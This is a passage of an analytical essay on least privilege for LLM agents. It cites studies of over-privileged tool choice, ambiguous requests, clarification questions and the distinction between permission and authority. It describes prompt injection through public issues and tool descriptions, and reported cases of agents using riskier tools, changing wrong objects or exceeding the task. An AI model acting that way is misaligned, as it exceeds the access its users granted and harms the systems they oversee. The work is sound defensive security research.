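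A request in ordinary language is often unclear about exactly what it covers. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for a shell that accepts ordinary language, gives the example of a request to delete all log files in the /logs directory. It is unclear whether to include subdirectories, what makes something a log file, and whether a hidden file such as .system.log counts. The user may not have thought about any of this. Someone who writes the command as code has to choose a pattern, though they may choose the wrong one.

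If a user asks an agent to delete files, the language model can choose which files and request the rights to delete them. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes a gate outside the model that checks each tool request and, if it approves, issues a short-lived signed capability for a particular action and resource. This could prevent the agent from using the capability on another file, but the model still chooses the file by interpreting the user's request.

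*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* describes a system in which a language model drafts the grant from the user's request and other sources. Before any action takes effect, a conventional program ensures that the grant does not exceed what the user authorised. If the user authorised deletions in /logs, however, a grant that includes .system.log and one that leaves it out could both pass. The system could avoid choosing between them by granting the right to delete everything in /logs, which is sufficient on any reading of the request but excessive on most.

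## The argument that a general-purpose agent has no fixed minimal set

A user who has an agent delete old log files in the morning may ask it to book a train in the afternoon. Deleting the files takes the right to delete them, while the booking takes a browser and a way to pay. Whoever set up the agent probably had neither request in mind. Several researchers conclude from cases like this that no fixed set of privileges can give a general-purpose agent least privilege. Laid out in full, the argument is:

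1. The privileges an agent needs depend on its job.
2. A general-purpose agent accepts jobs without a fixed limit.
3. For almost every privilege the user holds, the user might ask for some job that requires it.
4. Therefore, a fixed set that is sufficient for every job contains almost all the user's privileges, and any much smaller fixed set fails on some job.

If a fixed set lacks some privilege p that the agent needs for a certain job, the set isn't sufficient for that job. The same reasoning, with inputs in place of jobs, gave the set U for a fixed program.

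Users can ask for a particular method, which supports the claim about almost every privilege even though one privilege can often substitute for another. Either email or the shared folder was enough to deliver the report in the earlier example, but once a user says "email it to her", access to the folder no longer helps.

The claim that a general-purpose agent has no fixed minimal set is slightly misleading. If the user's full privileges are enough for all the agent's jobs, a minimal set exists, but it is nearly the full set, so granting it restricts almost nothing.

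Parkinson and colleagues argue more modestly that a set of privileges sufficient for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any one task requires. This doesn't depend on the agent accepting unlimited jobs. Any set that lets their coding assistant repair the build is excessive for summarising issues, even if those are its only two tasks. But wwwcount's list also exceeds what a single visit requires, and few people would call that a failure of least privilege, because the excess is small. The premise about unlimited jobs matters because it makes the excess large.

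### "All possible programs at once"

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks the permissions it needs from Android's list and shows them to the user at installation. Other people can then analyse the app's code to check whether it needs those permissions. They argue that an agent has no equivalent of the app, because a language model can compute so many different functions that it "represents all possible programs at once". It also has no equivalent of the developer, only a user who types a task and may know nothing about security.

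The phrase about all possible programs conflates what a model can compute with what an agent needs. A Python interpreter can run any Python program, but it needs very little access to run a script that only adds up a column of numbers. A model without tools can't open a file. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only through a Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with the right access tokens. An agent's needs depend on its jobs and tools, so the model's versatility doesn't by itself show that the agent needs many privileges.

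The argument that a general-purpose agent has no fixed minimal set works better as a point about analysis. Koved and colleagues could work out a Java program's permissions by tracing calls back from the permission checks in its code. A language model's weights contain no such checks or calls to trace, and the sequence of actions for a task doesn't exist until the agent produces it. This difficulty is separate from undecidability, which arises even for finished programs.

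### What is new since the shell

The argument applies equally to a command shell. But agents receive their jobs differently than shells do, which makes it harder to work out what a job needs.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent given the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". They derive a policy that lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but use nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. This seems right, but it takes some interpretation. A shell command names a program and often the files it should use, whereas this task doesn't mention a comment box, and a colleague who received the same message might wonder whether to close the issue as well.

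An agent's user also needs to know less than someone who types shell commands, who may be careless about security but has to know which program to run. The agent's user can ask for a result without knowing which services the agent will use to get it. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's advice to "enable only the connectors needed for the current task", where connectors are links to outside services. They describe this as least privilege enforced by hand. To follow the advice, users must judge which connectors a task needs, and many may be unable to.

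The largest difference is that an agent can legitimately take up new instructions while it works. Suppose the user now asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and decides to summarise both to give a complete answer. Many users would be pleased with this. Agents also learn to use tools by reading their descriptions, and they follow links they find on web pages. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this ability to take up new instructions highly desirable because users don't have to specify everything in their first message.

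They compare it to dynamic code loading, in which a program such as a browser fetches more code after it starts. But a website's owner chooses which scripts its pages load, and the program `make`, which also picks up instructions after it starts, reads them from a file that somebody wrote for that purpose. An agent may find instructions in any text it reads, and nobody has necessarily chosen or checked them.

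Prompt injection enters by the same route. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an injection from a useful adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but they say current agents have no good way to establish its source. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in its data would not be enough, because the model still has to use the data to decide what to do. For example, a tool's description might include misleading examples of how to call it, and the agent might copy them.

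If any text that an agent reads could redefine its job, an attacker could make access to the user's private code necessary for that job by writing "publish the user's private code" in a public issue. Least privilege would then forbid nothing, so the job has to be what the user, or someone else with the authority to set it, has asked for. What the agent reads may inform how it does that job, but can't add a new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires explicit authorisation for any escalation of access.

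New instructions make the argument apply to a grant that lasts for a single task, as well as to one that lasts for the agent's lifetime. If the summary actually requires the second issue, a grant fixed at the start and limited to issue 745 is too small. The task may still have had a minimal set, but nobody could have listed it before the agent opened the issue.

### Operators who narrow the job

The organisation that deploys an agent can limit the jobs it accepts, so the premise that agents accept jobs without a fixed limit is often false. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* places this organisation, the operator, between the user and the agent. The operator selects the model and the tools, sets the policies, supplies the credentials and may prohibit actions that a user requests. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that deployers fit an agent's scope to the setting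 in which it works. An agent deployed this way has somebody to write its policy, even if that person didn't build the model.

Suppose a hotel deploys an agent that only answers guests' questions about their bookings. The agent needs to read bookings, but it doesn't need the payroll even if a guest asks about salaries, because answering that question isn't its job. A fixed set of privileges, far smaller than the hotel's own, is enough for everything the agent is supposed to do. That set may still be excessive for each question, since it covers every guest's booking, but the excess is more like wwwcount's than a shell's.

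Some purposes narrow the privileges less. In their draft for NIST, Booth and colleagues suggest studying agents that help staff with everyday work, such as managing calendars, writing policy documents and recommending decisions. They expect these agents to need access to multiple data sources. An operator could truthfully describe such an agent's purpose as "office work" and still have to give it much of an office worker's access.

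The premise is most plausible for agents that people install for themselves, such as OpenClaw. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) notes that people can extend these agents with skills and plugins. The user is also the operator, and presumably chose a general-purpose agent to avoid restricting its jobs. Each new plugin may add jobs that nobody had in mind when the agent was set up.

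*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that developers often grant agents broad privileges, as the argument predicts. But this is weak evidence that agents need them, because granting broad privileges is also the least work for developers.

### How concentrated tool use is

Even if users could give an agent any job, they might nearly always ask for the same few things. A small fixed set of permissions would then cover almost every job, and the jobs it didn't cover might be too rare to matter.

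There is good evidence that people use agents mostly for software work. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for such work accounted for 90% of server downloads. However, downloads don't show whether an agent ever called a tool, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

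Use is less concentrated in records of actual calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* reports that in the same study, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few percentage points. Queries to Comet, an agent that works in a web browser, were more widely spread, with only 30% concerning computing and mathematics in Stein's comparison of usage studies.

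Individual tools show a similar pattern. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has dozens of built-in tools, but four of them made up 92% of its calls in the runs that *GenericAgent* (2026) describes. Half of all calls went to a tool that starts further agents, and the other three tools fetched web pages, read files and wrote files. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on workshops in which curators of biological data used Claude Code. Bash, a tool that runs shell commands, made up 47% of the 5,816 calls there, but it wasn't among the four leading tools in the *GenericAgent* runs. Each group of runs relied on a few tools, but a fixed set based on one group could have left out the tool that the other used most.

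A short list of tools can also cover many different privileges. The curators' agent used Bash to fetch material from online databases, run Python scripts and operate a specialised command-line program, each of which requires different access. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that Bash accounted for 53% to 80% of calls on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, depending on the configuration. It also found that the commands inside those calls varied substantially with the kind of work. Permission to use Bash is therefore a poor description of what the agent needs, and unless the commands are restricted, it gives the agent all the access the account has.

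Agents with fewer tools may need broader ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared agents that fix software bugs. MASAI had many specialised tools, while OpenHands had fewer and relied more on Bash, whichever language model it used. Because Bash can run arbitrary commands, an administrator could not tell which agent was more restricted by counting their tools. Broad tools also gained share in Stein's data, where tools that work in open-ended environments, for example by controlling a browser or running arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months.

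Rare needs can also disrupt a larger share of tasks than of calls, because one refused call can stop a whole task. The curators' sessions averaged about 38 calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of needing something outside the fixed set, about 32% of 38-call sessions would have at least one refusal. The true figure would probably be lower, since unusual needs tend to occur together in the same session, but a set that covers 99% of calls could still be too small for many users.

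These measurements are better evidence for a small standing grant that can be extended than for a fixed one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, using an audit to recommend changes to the owner. If an agent has had to request the same extra privilege in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the audit recommends making it permanent. Unused privileges become candidates for removal. They caution that frequent use shows that the agent needs a privilege, not that holding it permanently is safe.

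### A fixed grant or the principle itself

How much the argument refutes depends on what counts as the agent's job. Christodorescu and colleagues, who call least privilege hard to apply to agents, define it as the minimum privilege an entity needs for its "stated function". If an agent's function is to do whatever its user asks, it may well need every privilege the user has. But when they discuss GitLab, they take the job to be the comment on issue 745 and write a very narrow policy for it. They say this policy becomes known only once the user has specified the task.

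Saltzer and Schroeder refer only to "the job", which could mean a whole role or a single task. Their military example favours the narrower reading, because a need to know concerns a particular document. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* describes least privilege for each individual task as the stated ideal since 1975. According to the paper, companies settled for granting privileges by role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. Saltzer and Schroeder did not state the ideal that specifically, but the explanation of why companies compromised is plausible. The argument about unlimited jobs is then an objection to granting privileges by role, not to the ideal of granting them for each task.

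Booth and colleagues' question about least privilege for unpredictable agents is difficult partly because it refers to the moment of deployment. In the same list of questions, they ask whether authorisation policies could change as an agent's context changes, such as when it gets new tools. If policies can change, nobody has to predict at deployment everything the agent will ever need.

Two conclusions still hold, each based on a different premise. If two of an agent's jobs have different least sets, no fixed set is least for both. Nearly every useful agent has such jobs, however narrow its purpose, and so do most ordinary programs. If an agent's jobs together require every privilege its user holds, only the user's full set is sufficient for all of them. The hotel's booking agent does not meet this second condition, but a personal agent that accepts any request nearly does.

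Neither conclusion implies that any particular job lacks a minimal set. The other requests an agent might receive have no bearing on whether "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" has a definite set of needs. An argument that it doesn't would have to be based on the request itself.

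## One underspecified task, several minimal sets

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "let the team know the build is fixed". The agent could read the build's status and then comment on the issue where somebody reported the failure, post in the team chat, or look up everybody's address and send an email. Each option needs a different set of privileges, and each set is minimal because removing any one privilege would leave the agent unable to check the build or unable to reach anybody.

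Reading the status is the only privilege all three sets share, and it isn't sufficient for the task because it doesn't let the agent inform anyone. The task therefore has no least set.

All this assumes the agent should check the build before it announces anything. The developer has already said the build is fixed, so perhaps the agent should just pass that on. In that case it doesn't need to read the build status either, and the three sets have no permission in common.

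Counting privileges is an obvious way to choose, but the comment and the chat need two each. Parkinson and colleagues, in their proposal for elastic least privilege, suggest weights of 1 for a read, 3 for a write and 9 for an administrative right. These weights also leave a tie:

| Way of telling the team | Privileges | Cost if a read is 1 and a write is 3 | Cost if a comment is 6 and a chat post is 5 |
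|---|---|---|---|
| Issue comment | read status, write comment | 4 | 7 |
| Team chat | read status, post in chat | 4 | 6 |
| Email | read status, read addresses, send email | 5 | 5 |

Choosing different weights for reads and writes can't break the tie, because the first two sets each contain one read and one write. The email set's total is always higher by one read. The order changes only if the owner weights some kinds of writing more heavily than others. In the last column, the owner has given more weight to writing in the issue, which is public, and in the chat, which customers can see, so the email set now has the lowest total.

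### Why one request has several minimal sets

Even if everybody agrees on the result, the agent may have several ways to achieve it. Suppose the developer names the five people who should get the message. The agent could still use either the chat or email, and describing the result in more detail wouldn't settle which. Somebody has to choose on other grounds, such as which rights they would rather not grant.

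A request can also have several readings. "The team" could mean the five developers who were waiting for the build or a whole department, some of whom can't open the issue. "Fixed" could mean that the latest build passed or that the repair has reached the version customers use. Each reading has its own sufficient sets of permissions. More detail does help here, because the developer knows what they meant or can decide.

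*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what a request can leave unclear into the action, the object and the environment. These correspond to attributes that NIST's model of attribute-based access control requires for an access decision. An unclear request therefore leaves out the same information needed to write a permission.

The standard of success may be unstated too. Suppose a given team member has a 60% chance of seeing an issue comment within a day, a 90% chance of seeing a chat post and a 92% chance of seeing an email, and that these chances are independent. If 90% is good enough, the agent can use either chat or email, so the task has two minimal sets. If the developer wants 99%, the agent needs both, because the chance of missing both is 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8%. Combining a comment with just one of them gives less than 97%. The stricter standard therefore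 produces a least set, though a larger one, with four privileges.

The earlier definitions treated each privilege set as either sufficient or not. If an agent sometimes fails, a set is sufficient only relative to a chosen success rate. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter when comparing harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. It ran each combination of task, model and harness three times. On incomplete or ambiguous requests, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw. But NullClaw agents succeeded all three times in 12.1% of cases, compared with 9.7% for Codex. Which harness is better therefore depends on whether the agent has to succeed once or every time, and the same could be true of two privilege sets.

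Finally, the rights an agent needs for the same request depend on its skill. Suppose the page with the build's status links to the right issue. A capable agent follows the link and comments, so it needs access only to that page and that issue. A weaker agent misses the link and has to search the whole project, so it needs the right to read every issue. An engineer can often work out what a fixed program needs by reading its code, but somebody has to test an agent to find out what it can do with a given set of rights. The answer may change when the provider updates the model.

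### When more data always helps

Some tasks have no clear point at which the agent has enough access. Suppose a manager asks an agent to estimate how many support requests will arrive next month. With the record of past requests, its estimate is typically within 20% of the true number. The release calendar improves this to 15%, the sales forecast to 13% and the staff's private messages to 12.5%. It isn't obvious which of these the agent needs.

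If the manager wants the best possible estimate, the agent needs all four sources. The task then has a least set, but it includes everybody's private messages, because any source that improves the estimate even slightly is necessary. If an error of 15% is acceptable, the agent can do without the messages and the sales forecast. Asking for an "estimate" doesn't specify which standard applies.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a conflict between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting its access to follow least privilege. The issue summary presents the same conflict, because each linked issue that improves the summary may link to others.

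The manager could sensibly stop adding sources when the next one would improve the estimate too little to justify the exposure. They could measure how much each source helps by testing on earlier months. But they would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for half a percentage point of accuracy, because neither the request nor the test determines that.

### What agents choose when every tool would do

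If an agent holds rights to several tools that would each do the job, the model has to pick one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents pick, using 544 scenarios in eight areas, including databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario has a user's request and six tools, any one of which can complete the task. Three are standard, and three are riskier because they have broader access, make longer-lasting changes or bypass checks. For example, an agent can enrol a student in a biology course through the advising system or by inserting a record directly into the database.

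Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a standard tool was insufficient or the difference in privilege was unclear. Every remaining scenario therefore has at least six minimal sets, one for each tool, so minimality doesn't determine which tool the agent should use.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the tools. Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing a tool h is over-privileged if U contains some tool l with p(l) < p(h). This definition works without a least set and treats tools at the same level as equally good, but somebody has to supply p.

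In the experiment, the first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error. A second call would succeed, and the riskier tools worked immediately. The agents had five turns. Six of the 11 models used a riskier tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried every standard tool. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a riskier tool first only five times, but it used one 13 times after one standard tool had failed and 35 times after two had.

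Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. Three used a riskier tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The two studies' results mostly agree for the larger models, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the first and 12.9% in the second, so the exact figures depend on the set-up. Parkinson and colleagues also tested three small models without the initial tool failures. The two Qwen models used a riskier tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of these scenarios, compared with 56.6% and 63.4% when the standard tools failed at first. This suggests that these models turn to powerful tools when something goes wrong, rather than generally preferring them.

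The main measure probably understates the problem. It doesn't count the use of a riskier tool if the agent has already tried each standard tool once, even though each would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5's rate was 18.0% by this measure, but it used a riskier tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Another unstated standard is how many times a tool must fail before the agent can rule it out, and outside a simulation an agent often can't know whether a second try will succeed.

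The rights an agent needs also depend on its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. When the researchers instructed it to prefer the least privilege and to retry after a failure, it completed 32.0% with the same tools. The standard tools are therefore sufficient only for an agent that retries after an error.

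These findings come from simulated tools with scripted errors, and several of the models tested now have newer versions. Yang and colleagues note that they tested small sets of interchangeable tools, not the larger and partly overlapping collections that real agents may have. Still, the studies are good evidence that an agent given several sufficient sets can't be relied on to choose the most modest one.

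### Is any minimal set good enough?

It hardly matters whether the agent announces the build in a comment or in the chat. Either set of permissions avoids unnecessary rights, and Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not as a demand for the single best design. A developer could reasonably grant whichever is more convenient.

This reply works for the build notice because both sets are modest, but it fails for the biology course. The right to insert records directly into the database is a minimal set, since removing it without granting anything else would leave the agent unable to enrol the student. Minimality only compares a set with its own subsets, so it can't show that the advising system is a better choice than the database.

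Describing the rights in more detail sometimes rules out one of the sets. If one tool can edit a single student's record and another can edit every record, the second tool's rights include the first's, so the second set is no longer minimal. But access to the advising system isn't part of access to the database, so someone has to compare different kinds of rights to choose between them.

### Letting the owner rank the sets

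The resource owner can make that comparison in advance by giving each privilege a positive weight and adding up the weights in each set. The sufficient set with the lowest total is always minimal, because any smaller sufficient set within it would have a lower total. The owner can settle ties with a fixed rule, such as preferring the chat. Every task the agent can do then has exactly one preferred set, even if it has no least set.

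Which minimal set is correct depends on the owner's ranking as well as the task, so nobody can work it out from the request alone. Two companies could give the same agent different rights for the same request and both claim to follow least privilege. This seems acceptable, since they may have different things to protect.

Some platforms provide part of a ranking. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub orders its repository roles from Read up to Admin, and that Amazon's cloud service sorts actions into classes such as List, Read, Write and Permissions management. An owner could adopt these classes but would still have to decide how a comment on GitHub compares with a message in a separate chat service.

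People also disagree about how to classify particular tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled 3,264 tools as read, write or administer and gave each a cost from 1 to 10. An independent rater labelled 150 of the tools and chose the same class for 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the researchers had chosen "write" and the rater "administer". The researchers' costs still separated the standard tools from the riskier ones in every scenario, so it may be fairly easy to tell an ordinary tool from a dangerous one but harder to rank tools that are closer in risk.

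Simple weights can also miss what makes a right sensitive. If every read has a weight of 1, looking up colleagues' addresses counts the same as checking the build. The proposal for elastic least privilege accounts for private data separately, by raising the cost it assigns as an agent comes closer to a forbidden combination of rights. It describes this cost as administrator-defined, not as an objective measure of how privileged an action is.

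An agent can learn to follow a ranking to some extent. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to try lower-privilege tools first, which cut its rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. General safety training was much less useful. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, made over-privileged choices more often after it was trained to refuse harmful requests, with the rate rising from 50.4% to 60.7%.

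But a ranking only helps once somebody knows which sets are sufficient. If "the team" includes people who never read the chat, the chat isn't sufficient, however favorably the owner's weights rank it. Those weights don't specify who belongs to the team.

### Asking the user

The agent could instead ask, "Do you want me to post this in the developers' chat or email the whole department?" The answer would settle both whom to tell and which rights to use. People often ask colleagues questions like this, and asking seems the most natural response to an unclear request.

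Agents often guess instead. According to *ClarEval* (2026), the most common failure of coding agents that work from a single message is to assume one reading without saying so. For example, an agent might take "clean up" to mean deleting incomplete data. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) compared agents' performance with full and damaged task descriptions. In 62 pairs of attempts in one simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one. It asked no question in 59 of those failures. In some of them, it put something in the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

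Guesses can have serious consequences when agents maintain live systems. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, each worded in 32 ways. The available tools and the correct action stayed the same, but some wordings named the exact object to change while others only mentioned something like "the old one". Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs affected the wrong object or went further than the task required. The paper gives these figures both for all runs and for runs in which the agent acted. Only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit, so the rates don't describe everyday requests. But the agents were barely less likely to act when the wording hinted that a mistake would affect shared or production systems, which makes their actions hard to excuse as reasonable guesses.

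Models differ widely in how often they ask the user for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each for 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then the agent has already used some rights, so whoever grants them has to decide what to allow before the agent asks.

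Huang and colleagues examined which kinds of gap in a task's instructions lead to useful questions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, some context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. The constraints covered things like what the agent could access and which actions needed approval. Five models in four harnesses made 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task and obeyed the constraints in 76.5% of runs. With the goal missing, they did both in only 12.5%. With the constraints missing, they finished the task as often as with complete instructions, in 77.5% of runs, but never while obeying all the constraints. This is partly because the evaluation enforced rules that the agents had not been given.

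Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points for unclear goals but only about 3 for unclear constraints, which appears to be mainly because the agents seldom asked about constraints. When the constraints were missing, the same calculation raised the share of runs that obeyed them from 4.7% to 9.4%, which suggests that agents asked a question in only about 5% to 10% of those runs. This is a particular problem for least privilege because the constraints determine which rights the agent may use.

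Training can make agents better at asking for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone wasn't enough, since it led models to ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They treat when to ask and how to ask as separate skills. In one test, an agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions together, it was right about whether to ask in about 84% of cases.

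An agent that asks good questions about the user's goal may still ask too few about which access rights it should have. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's use of tools. By that test, an agent that knows exactly whom to notify has little reason to ask whether to use chat or email, since either would achieve the goal. The developer might still care which one it uses, because one of them requires access to everybody's address.

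Asking about every such choice would tire users, and those who approve nearly every permission prompt may not think carefully about later questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the outcome, and distinguishes questions users can answer from those they can't. The developer can easily say who belongs to the team. They may never have considered whether 90% of the team is enough, but they could decide on the spot. They probably can't say whether this agent needs to read every issue in the project to find the right one, and the agent may not know until it has tried.

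## Permission and effective authority

When an agent tells its team that a build is fixed, through whatever channel, somebody may act on the message. If the release manager publishes the new version in response, the agent has affected what customers run, although it has no permission to publish anything. A list of the agent's privileges doesn't show this effect because it covers only what the agent may do itself.

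The word "privilege" can blur the distinction Miller and Shapiro draw between permission and authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority is everything it can cause by using its permissions or by interacting in permitted ways with other programs. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example in which Alice and Bob could be people or programs. Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but he may talk to Alice, who has that permission and writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. If Alice stops doing what he asks, he loses that authority, although nobody has changed a permission.

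Miller adapted the distinction from a 1979 paper by Bishop and Snyder about how information moves through a system. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice grants Bob the right to read it, the transfer is de jure, and the access controls record it. If she reads the file and sends him a copy of the text, the transfer is de facto, and the access controls still deny him the file. Miller applies the distinction to access rights in general, so it also covers what Bob can change.

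The terms "permission" and "authority" still confuse people. When Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed replacements for them on a capabilities mailing list, Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read a home page's file, but the server shows the contents to anyone who requests the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Someone who checked only permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a program's authority changes whenever the programs it calls change their behavior, even if its own permissions stay the same.

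### Least permission or least authority

Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and he calls the difference enormous. According to an essay from Blockchain Commons, many modern discussions of the principle treat the two as the same.

Saltzer and Schroeder's wording suggests that least privilege applies to permissions, since an administrator can write down and grant a "set of privileges". But their reasons for the principle, limiting damage and reducing interactions among privileged programs, support applying it to authority. The damage from an error includes whatever other programs do as a result, and a program's authority comes to exceed its permissions through interactions with other programs.

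The two readings can rank the same privilege sets differently. Suppose the agent can announce the repair either in the team chat or by email, and a program watches the chat and publishes a new version whenever a message contains the word "fixed". Posting in the chat and sending email each require a single permission, and each permission belongs to a minimal set. But permission to post in the chat also lets the agent publish software. An owner who cares about authority would choose email, and couldn't discover the reason by studying the agent's permissions.

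Miller also points out that permissions depend on the level of description, while authority does not. An agent may have a tool that only opens proposals for code changes, which looks like a modest permission, but the server behind the tool may have a token that can rewrite or delete every repository. Descriptions at the level of tools and of credentials are both correct, and a privilege set that is minimal among tools may depend on one that is far from minimal among credentials.

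### Four bounds on what a program can reach

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) replaced Miller's informal definitions with formal ones, using a small model of a programming language. It distinguishes current, eventual, behavioural and topological bounds on permission and authority. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) restates the definitions, using "maximal" instead of "topological".

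For a given program and a state s of the system, let D(s) be the set of objects that the program can access directly in s. Let E(s) be the set of objects that it could change by making a request in s. If s is the present state, D(s) is the program's current permission and E(s) is its current authority. Each of the other bounds takes the union of D(s), or of E(s), over a collection of present and future states:

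- The eventual bound includes every state that the programs can reach when they run as written.
- The behavioural bound includes every state that fits a description of how the programs behave. The description may leave a lot open.
- The topological bound includes every state that the system's rules allow, whatever the programs do.

If the description is accurate, the eventual set lies inside the behavioural set, which lies inside the topological set. A small graph shows how the sets can differ. Each arrow is a permission to send requests to a program or write to a resource.

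```
agent → release program → test site
                        → live website
                        → backup
                        → customer database
```

The agent sends pages to the release program. Until Friday, the program puts pages on the test site, and from Saturday it puts them on the live website. It never uses its right to write to the backup, and it never passes on its rights. The owner hasn't read all the program's code, but has checked that the program never writes to the database and never shares its rights. Apart from the release program itself, the agent can change the resources in the last column.

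| Bound | What the agent can access directly | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Current | release program | test site |
| Eventual | release program | test site, live website |
| Behavioural | release program | test site, live website, backup |
| Topological | release program and all four resources | all four resources |

Suppose the owner wants to know whether the agent can ever change the live website. The agent will be able to change it from Saturday, but the current, eventual and behavioural bounds on permission all exclude the website. This is why Miller classes bounds on permission as unsafe for such questions. The topological bound on permission includes the website, but only because the release program might hand over its rights. If the system's rules prevented that, this bound would also exclude the website, even though the agent could still change it.

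Eventual authority gives the correct answer, but in general nobody can calculate it, for much the same reason that nobody can calculate a program's exact needs. A larger set that contains it is easier to calculate and still useful. If the database is outside a valid bound on the agent's authority, the agent can't change it. The backup is inside the bound, which only means that the agent might be able to change it. *authority question* (Aldrich, 2021) describes a programming language that works this way, by deliberately overestimating what each function can do.

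Calculating the topological bound on authority usually requires only following the arrows, but this bound treats every program as hostile, so it makes many harmless arrangements look dangerous. Miller prefers the behavioural bound, which is the smallest of these sets that is both safe and feasible to calculate. In the example, it rules out the database because the owner checked that the release program never writes to the database and never shares its own rights. These checks didn't require the owner to predict anything about the agent.

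Koepe and Miller disagree about whether a program can have permission without authority. Koepe gives an example of one that does, because it has a reference to an object but its code never uses the reference to change anything. Miller, in the discussion that Nicol started, insists that permission never exceeds authority. Koepe counts the effects that the code as written can produce, while Miller seems to count everything the permission makes possible. Miller's approach is safer for AI agents, because a prompt injection can lead an agent to use a right it has never used before.

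### Code that runs with other credentials

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as all the operations on resources that it can cause its deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. This definition is narrower than Miller's definition of authority because it doesn't mention people. Their proposed system still can't measure all of an agent's effective authority, because the component that issues credentials has a record only of the rights it has issued. They list several things that widen the gap between issued rights and effective authority, including tokens that tool servers keep and confused deputies, which are programs that use their own rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

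An agent can also exceed its own permissions by writing code, because a program runs with the rights of whoever starts it, possibly weeks later and on another machine. For example, an agent without network access can write a script that uses the network when a developer runs it.

Suppose an agent's job is to suggest repairs to one repository and discuss them with the developers. It can read the repository, propose changes and send messages to the team, but it can't merge a change into the main version, deploy anything, read passwords or alter permissions. These permissions are the minimum for the job, and most security engineers would probably consider them modest.

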